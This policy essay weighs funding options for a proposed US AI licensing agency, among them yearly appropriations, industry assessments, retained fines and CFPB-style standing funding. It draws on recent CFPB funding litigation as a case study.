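Congress can't stop a president from dismissing the leaders of an AI licensing agency, but it decides where the agency's money comes from. Bennet and Welch's commission would have to ask Congress for money every year. Congress could instead fund the agency by charging AI companies, let it keep the fines it collects, or give it a permanent right to money from another source. All of these would make the agency less dependent on a yearly vote, but some would make it more dependent on the companies it licenses.

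### A yearly vote in Congress

Section 20 of Bennet and Welch's U.S. Senate bill authorizes $100 million for fiscal year 2023, $200 million for 2024, $300 million for 2025, $450 million for 2026 and $500 million for each year from 2027 to 2032, a total of $4.05 billion over ten years. The rising amounts are sensible for an agency that starts with no staff, but the first $100 million was unrealistic because the senators introduced the bill less than five months before fiscal 2023 ended.

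By comparison, Congress gave the FTC about $426 million for fiscal 2025. The FTC polices fraud, privacy and mergers across most of the economy. A platform commission that received its full $500 million would have about 17% more.

None of the $4.05 billion is guaranteed, because an authorization provides no money. Each year the president would propose a figure, the appropriations committees would write their own, and both houses would have to pass a bill. Congress could appropriate all, some or none of the authorized amount, and the commission could not sue for the rest.

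Congress often misses its October 1 deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate. This most affects agencies that are supposed to grow. Congress funded the whole of fiscal 2025 this way, so a commission that had received $200 million in 2024 would probably have received about the same amount in 2025, rather than the $300 million in the bill.

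If Congress passes no funding for an agency, most of its staff must stop work, as happened for 43 days from October 1, 2025. As with a lost quorum, a shutdown would block new models if the law required a license before release, but if the law let a company release its model whenever the agency missed a deadline, the company could just wait for the deadline to pass. A statute that relies on yearly funding should therefore pause the agency's deadlines during a shutdown.

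The appropriations committees can also attach conditions to an agency's funding. For about a decade they have barred the SEC from finalizing a rule that would make companies disclose their political spending. A similar condition could bar an AI agency from spending money reviewing open models. A company that failed to defeat the licensing law might find it much easier to get a one-sentence condition into a thousand-page spending bill.

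The president can influence an agency's funding even after Congress has approved it. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion of this while a lawsuit continued. A president could try the same with the budget of an AI agency that had refused a license to a favored company.

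### Bills with little or no money

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill provides no new funding, so the energy secretary would have to pay for the tests with money Congress had given the department for other work, or persuade Congress to add more. The summaries from Warren's and Graham's offices describe their commission's powers but not its budget or source of money. Unless Congress gave it a separate source, the commission would need yearly appropriations, as most agencies do.

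The FRONTIER Act's fee for large developers wouldn't necessarily fund the office that collects it, because a law dating from 1849 generally requires officials to deposit the money they receive into the Treasury. An agency can keep it only if Congress allows that.

An office inside the Commerce Department, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act or in Romney's bill, would normally get its money from the department's appropriation and compete for it with the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. For fiscal 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the department's AI Safety Institute, a fiftieth of what Bennet and Welch envisioned for a mature commission.

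Warner's bill gives the job of examining AI models to the National Security Agency, which already has a large budget and could start quickly. But that budget is secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency was spending enough to examine the models properly in 21 days.

### Charging the companies

A license fee is a charge to an applicant for the review of its product, while an assessment is a charge on every company in an industry, whether or not it has an application pending.

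The FDA charges more than $4 million to review most new drugs, and fees supply nearly half of its budget. The drug fees began in 1992, when the agency had too few reviewers and companies were waiting years for decisions. The companies agreed to pay, and the FDA committed to deadlines. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

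The fees that drug companies pay the FDA have funded faster reviews, which helped patients as well as the companies. But the fees came with review deadlines, which may have made approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed the data. An AI agency that needed fees might have to accept similar deadlines, and nobody yet knows how long a thorough test of a frontier model takes.

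Fees don't necessarily free an agency from Congress either. The FDA can collect and spend them only as appropriations laws allow, so during the 2025 shutdown it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission saves taxpayers money by recovering nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still votes on that budget every year.

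The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, by contrast, bills national banks twice a year, mainly according to their assets, and spends the money without a vote in Congress. But a bank can exchange its national charter for a state one and stop paying the comptroller, which gives the comptroller some reason to keep banks happy.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks until 2011, shows the risk of funding a regulator with fees from the firms it oversees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the thrift office. Washington Mutual, the largest institution the thrift office oversaw, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, while the office did little to make the bank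 correct them. The bank failed in September 2008, and two years later Congress voted to abolish the office.

Industry fees don't fully explain the Office of Thrift Supervision's failures before the 2008 financial crisis, since regulators that didn't rely on fees also missed it. AI developers also couldn't switch regulators, as banks could, if Congress created only one. But Washington Mutual supplied less than a sixth of the Office's funding, and a single frontier developer could easily supply a larger share of an AI agency's.

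### Five payers or fifty

Suppose the agency needs $500 million a year, the highest figure in Bennet and Welch's bill, and gets all of it from developers. The table compares an equal split among five large developers, an equal split among 50 firms, and a split in which five large developers pay 80% and 45 smaller ones pay the rest.

| Who pays | Yearly bill for each | Share of the agency's budget | New bill if one large payer leaves |
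|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers equally | $100 million | 20% | $125 million |
| Fifty firms equally | $10 million | 2% | $10.2 million |
| Five large, 45 smaller | $80 million or $2.2 million | 16% or 0.4% | $100 million for each remaining large payer |

A large developer could afford $100 million, which would be 2% of revenue for a company that just met the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold. The agency would have more trouble doing without the money. If each employee costs $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, losing one of five payers would mean losing the funding for 250 people, and the director would know this even if the company never mentioned it.

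If fifty firms paid equally, the agency would lose about 25 jobs if one of them left. But an equal split would be very unfair to the smaller firms. A firm with $50 million in revenue, where the FRONTIER Act's lower tier starts, would owe a fifth of its revenue. Charging by ability to pay is fairer, but as the last row shows, it brings back much of the dependence on a few companies. Adding 45 small payers lowers each large developer's share only from 20% to 16%.

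Congress can reduce the problem more by charging every developer above a certain size, whether or not it holds a license. If a developer owes $100 million a year only while it is licensed, revoking its license costs the agency a fifth of its income. If the developer owes the money either way, the agency can refuse OpenAI a license and OpenAI still owes its share, so the fee no longer gives officials a reason to grant the license.

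The statute should also contain the formula, so that the agency can't offer anyone a discount, and the Treasury could collect the money. The agency could still lose income if a developer shrank, merged with another or went out of business, perhaps because the agency had refused it a license. The formula could recover the loss by raising the other companies' bills the following year, and a reserve equal to six months of the agency's spending would cover the shortfall until then.

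Such an assessment would probably survive a court challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for phone and internet service in rural areas and elsewhere. Congress had left the FCC to work out the amount, and the Court found that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance. If Congress wrote a formula for the AI agency's assessment into the statute, challengers would have less to dispute.

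The companies could still lobby Congress to reduce the assessment, and all five large developers would want that. But they would need a bill that outsiders could read, and no company could strike a private bargain with the officials reviewing its model. Taxpayers might also reasonably pay part of the cost, since they benefit if the agency prevents a disaster. That would make the agency less dependent on the companies, but Congress would again have to vote each year on that part of the money.

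### Keeping the fines

Penalties imposed by Bennet and Welch's commission would go to the Treasury, not the commission. Under section 17(b), a platform that knowingly broke the law would owe them "to the United States". The commission would set the amount, up to 15% of the platform's worldwide revenue in the previous year, and could also order a company to compensate victims.

The senators were right not to let the commission keep penalties. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty would be $7.5 billion, enough to fund a commission with a $500 million annual budget for 15 years. If the commission could keep even a small part of that, it would have a strong reason to pursue rich companies instead of dangerous ones. Its income from penalties would also be erratic, and would fall to nothing if every company obeyed the law.

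Letting the agency keep the penalties it collects also carries a legal risk. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received extra pay only when he convicted someone. In 1980 the Court let the Labor Department keep certain child-labor penalties, partly because the official who imposed them acted more like a prosecutor than a judge and the penalties made up less than 1% of the agency's budget. An AI commission that decided cases itself and paid its staff mostly from penalties would be much closer to the mayor's position.

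### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the best test of funding an agency without annual appropriations. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, which funds itself mainly with interest on the bonds it holds. Each quarter the Fed must transfer the amount the bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly cap. Congress originally set the cap at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Neither the appropriations committees nor the White House budget office has to approve the amount.

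Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows spending only under appropriations made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, seven to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Gorsuch, thought the arrangement let the bureau fund its own agenda without control by Congress. After that ruling, Congress could probably fund an AI agency in the same way.

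The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requests its money from the Fed, an arrangement meant to keep the White House budget office away from its funding. The money looked very safe, but since *Seila Law* the president had been able to fire the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, the head of the budget office, the bureau's acting head as well, which put him in charge of requesting its money. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it already had $711.6 million. He also halted most of the bureau's work.

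Congress also cut the CFPB's funding. Senate Republicans first proposed lowering the cap to zero in the 2025 budget law, but the Senate's parliamentarian found that this broke the rules for bills that need only a simple majority. They then lowered it from 12% to 6.5%. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* puts the new limit at $445 million, down from $785.4 million in 2024. Standing funding survives ordinary deadlock because it continues if Congress does nothing, but a party with a narrow majority can still cut it almost in half.

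In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that Vought could not ask for money, because the statute funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings". The department read "earnings" as profits, and the Fed had been making losses since 2022, largely because it was paying banks more interest than before. The bureau's employees' union went back to Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who had already blocked mass layoffs, according to Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*. On December 30 she ruled that earnings meant everything the Fed takes in. She called the government's theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025).

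Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the theory, arguing that her reading creates a constitutional problem because it lets the bureau draw money while the Fed is running a loss. The argument has some merit. The Fed normally sends its profits to the Treasury, so in a good year the bureau spends money that taxpayers would otherwise have received. This is less obviously true when there is no profit. But Congress could have written "profits" and didn't, and it would be odd to let a bureau meant to protect borrowers close whenever interest rates rose quickly.

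Vought complied in January 2026 and requested $145 million, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*. That was about a third of the yearly limit. In March, California judge Edward Davila ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds, in a case brought by three nonprofit groups. He saw no authority for the head of another agency to tell the Fed how to calculate its earnings, Banking Dive reported. His order had no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

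A third court agreed in September, in a case brought by a coalition of states. *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the federal court in Oregon found the refusal unlawful and unconstitutional, and ruled that Vought's successor, Mark Paoletta, must request the money the bureau needs. The constitutional holding could matter to an AI agency because, if other courts follow it, a president's appointee would not be allowed to cancel a standing appropriation by declining to request it.

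Other judges stopped the administration from dismissing most of the bureau's staff. It first tried to cut up to 90%, then proposed cutting about two-thirds, which an appeals court blocked in June (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Saving the bureau took several lawsuits and more than a year. An AI agency that did little for a year could miss several generations of models.

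### The Senate bill for mandatory transfers

On June 4, 2026, all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Warren, introduced a bill to fund the CFPB without requiring its director to request the money. According to the committee's *Banking Democrats Introduce Bill to Automatically and Fully Fund the CFPB* (2026), the bill would require transfers of at least 12% of the Fed's operating expenses, up to the amount "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work. No Republican joined them, and Warren spoke of funding the bureau "when we take back Congress".

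A compulsory minimum would close the gap that Vought used, and it would make arguments about the Fed's profits much less useful. The upper limit is riskier. Under existing law, the director decides how much is reasonably necessary. If the bill left that decision to the director, a hostile one could name a very small amount, and a court would have to decide whether the minimum applied anyway. An AI statute should avoid this by specifying a sum, an inflation adjustment and a payment date.

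Even a well-drafted transfer clause can't make a director spend the money well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had enough money when its acting director, Russell Vought, stopped most of its work. Congress would have to attach duties to the funding, such as testing every covered model within a fixed time, keeping a minimum number of technical staff and publishing the unspent balance each quarter. It should also specify who can sue if the agency neglects these duties. A union, nonprofits and states were willing to go to court to defend the bureau, but a new AI agency might not have such support.

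### Guaranteed money under a president's appointee

By July 2026 the administration had found uses for the bureau. Politico reported that it had leased new offices, was increasing supervision of small lenders that serve low-income communities and had issued a rule that made it harder for immigrants to get loans. A spokeswoman said Vought was bringing the bureau back within the law. But Vought still told a House panel that month that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to restrict its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

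Guaranteed funding therefore helps whoever controls the agency's leadership. When a for-cause clause still protected agency heads, it made sense to protect their budget from Congress too, because the two provisions together gave them room to disagree with politicians. Now the president can replace the head at will, and the replacement keeps the budget protection. If a president used an AI agency to harass a company for its politics, Congress could not stop the agency by leaving it out of the next spending bill and would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

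This is the strongest argument for a yearly vote, but I doubt it justifies leaving the agency's whole budget to appropriations. Cutting a budget is a crude way to stop abuse, because it takes money from the scientists testing for biological weapons as well as the officials harassing the company. Congress would also have to notice the abuse and agree about it in time. Narrow powers and court review would address the abuse more directly.

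Congress could instead split the agency's funding. An assessment fixed by statute could pay for testing and inspections, where the main danger is that the agency will do too little, while Congress voted each year on the budget for penalties and new rules. A hostile Congress could then weaken enforcement without stopping the government from learning what the models can do. A president's appointee could still neglect the testing, but that would be easier to prove, because the money would be available and the statute would require the work.

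The assessment could also expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. A shorter period would give Congress more control, but the companies would negotiate the terms more often, as drug makers do with the FDA's five-year renewals.
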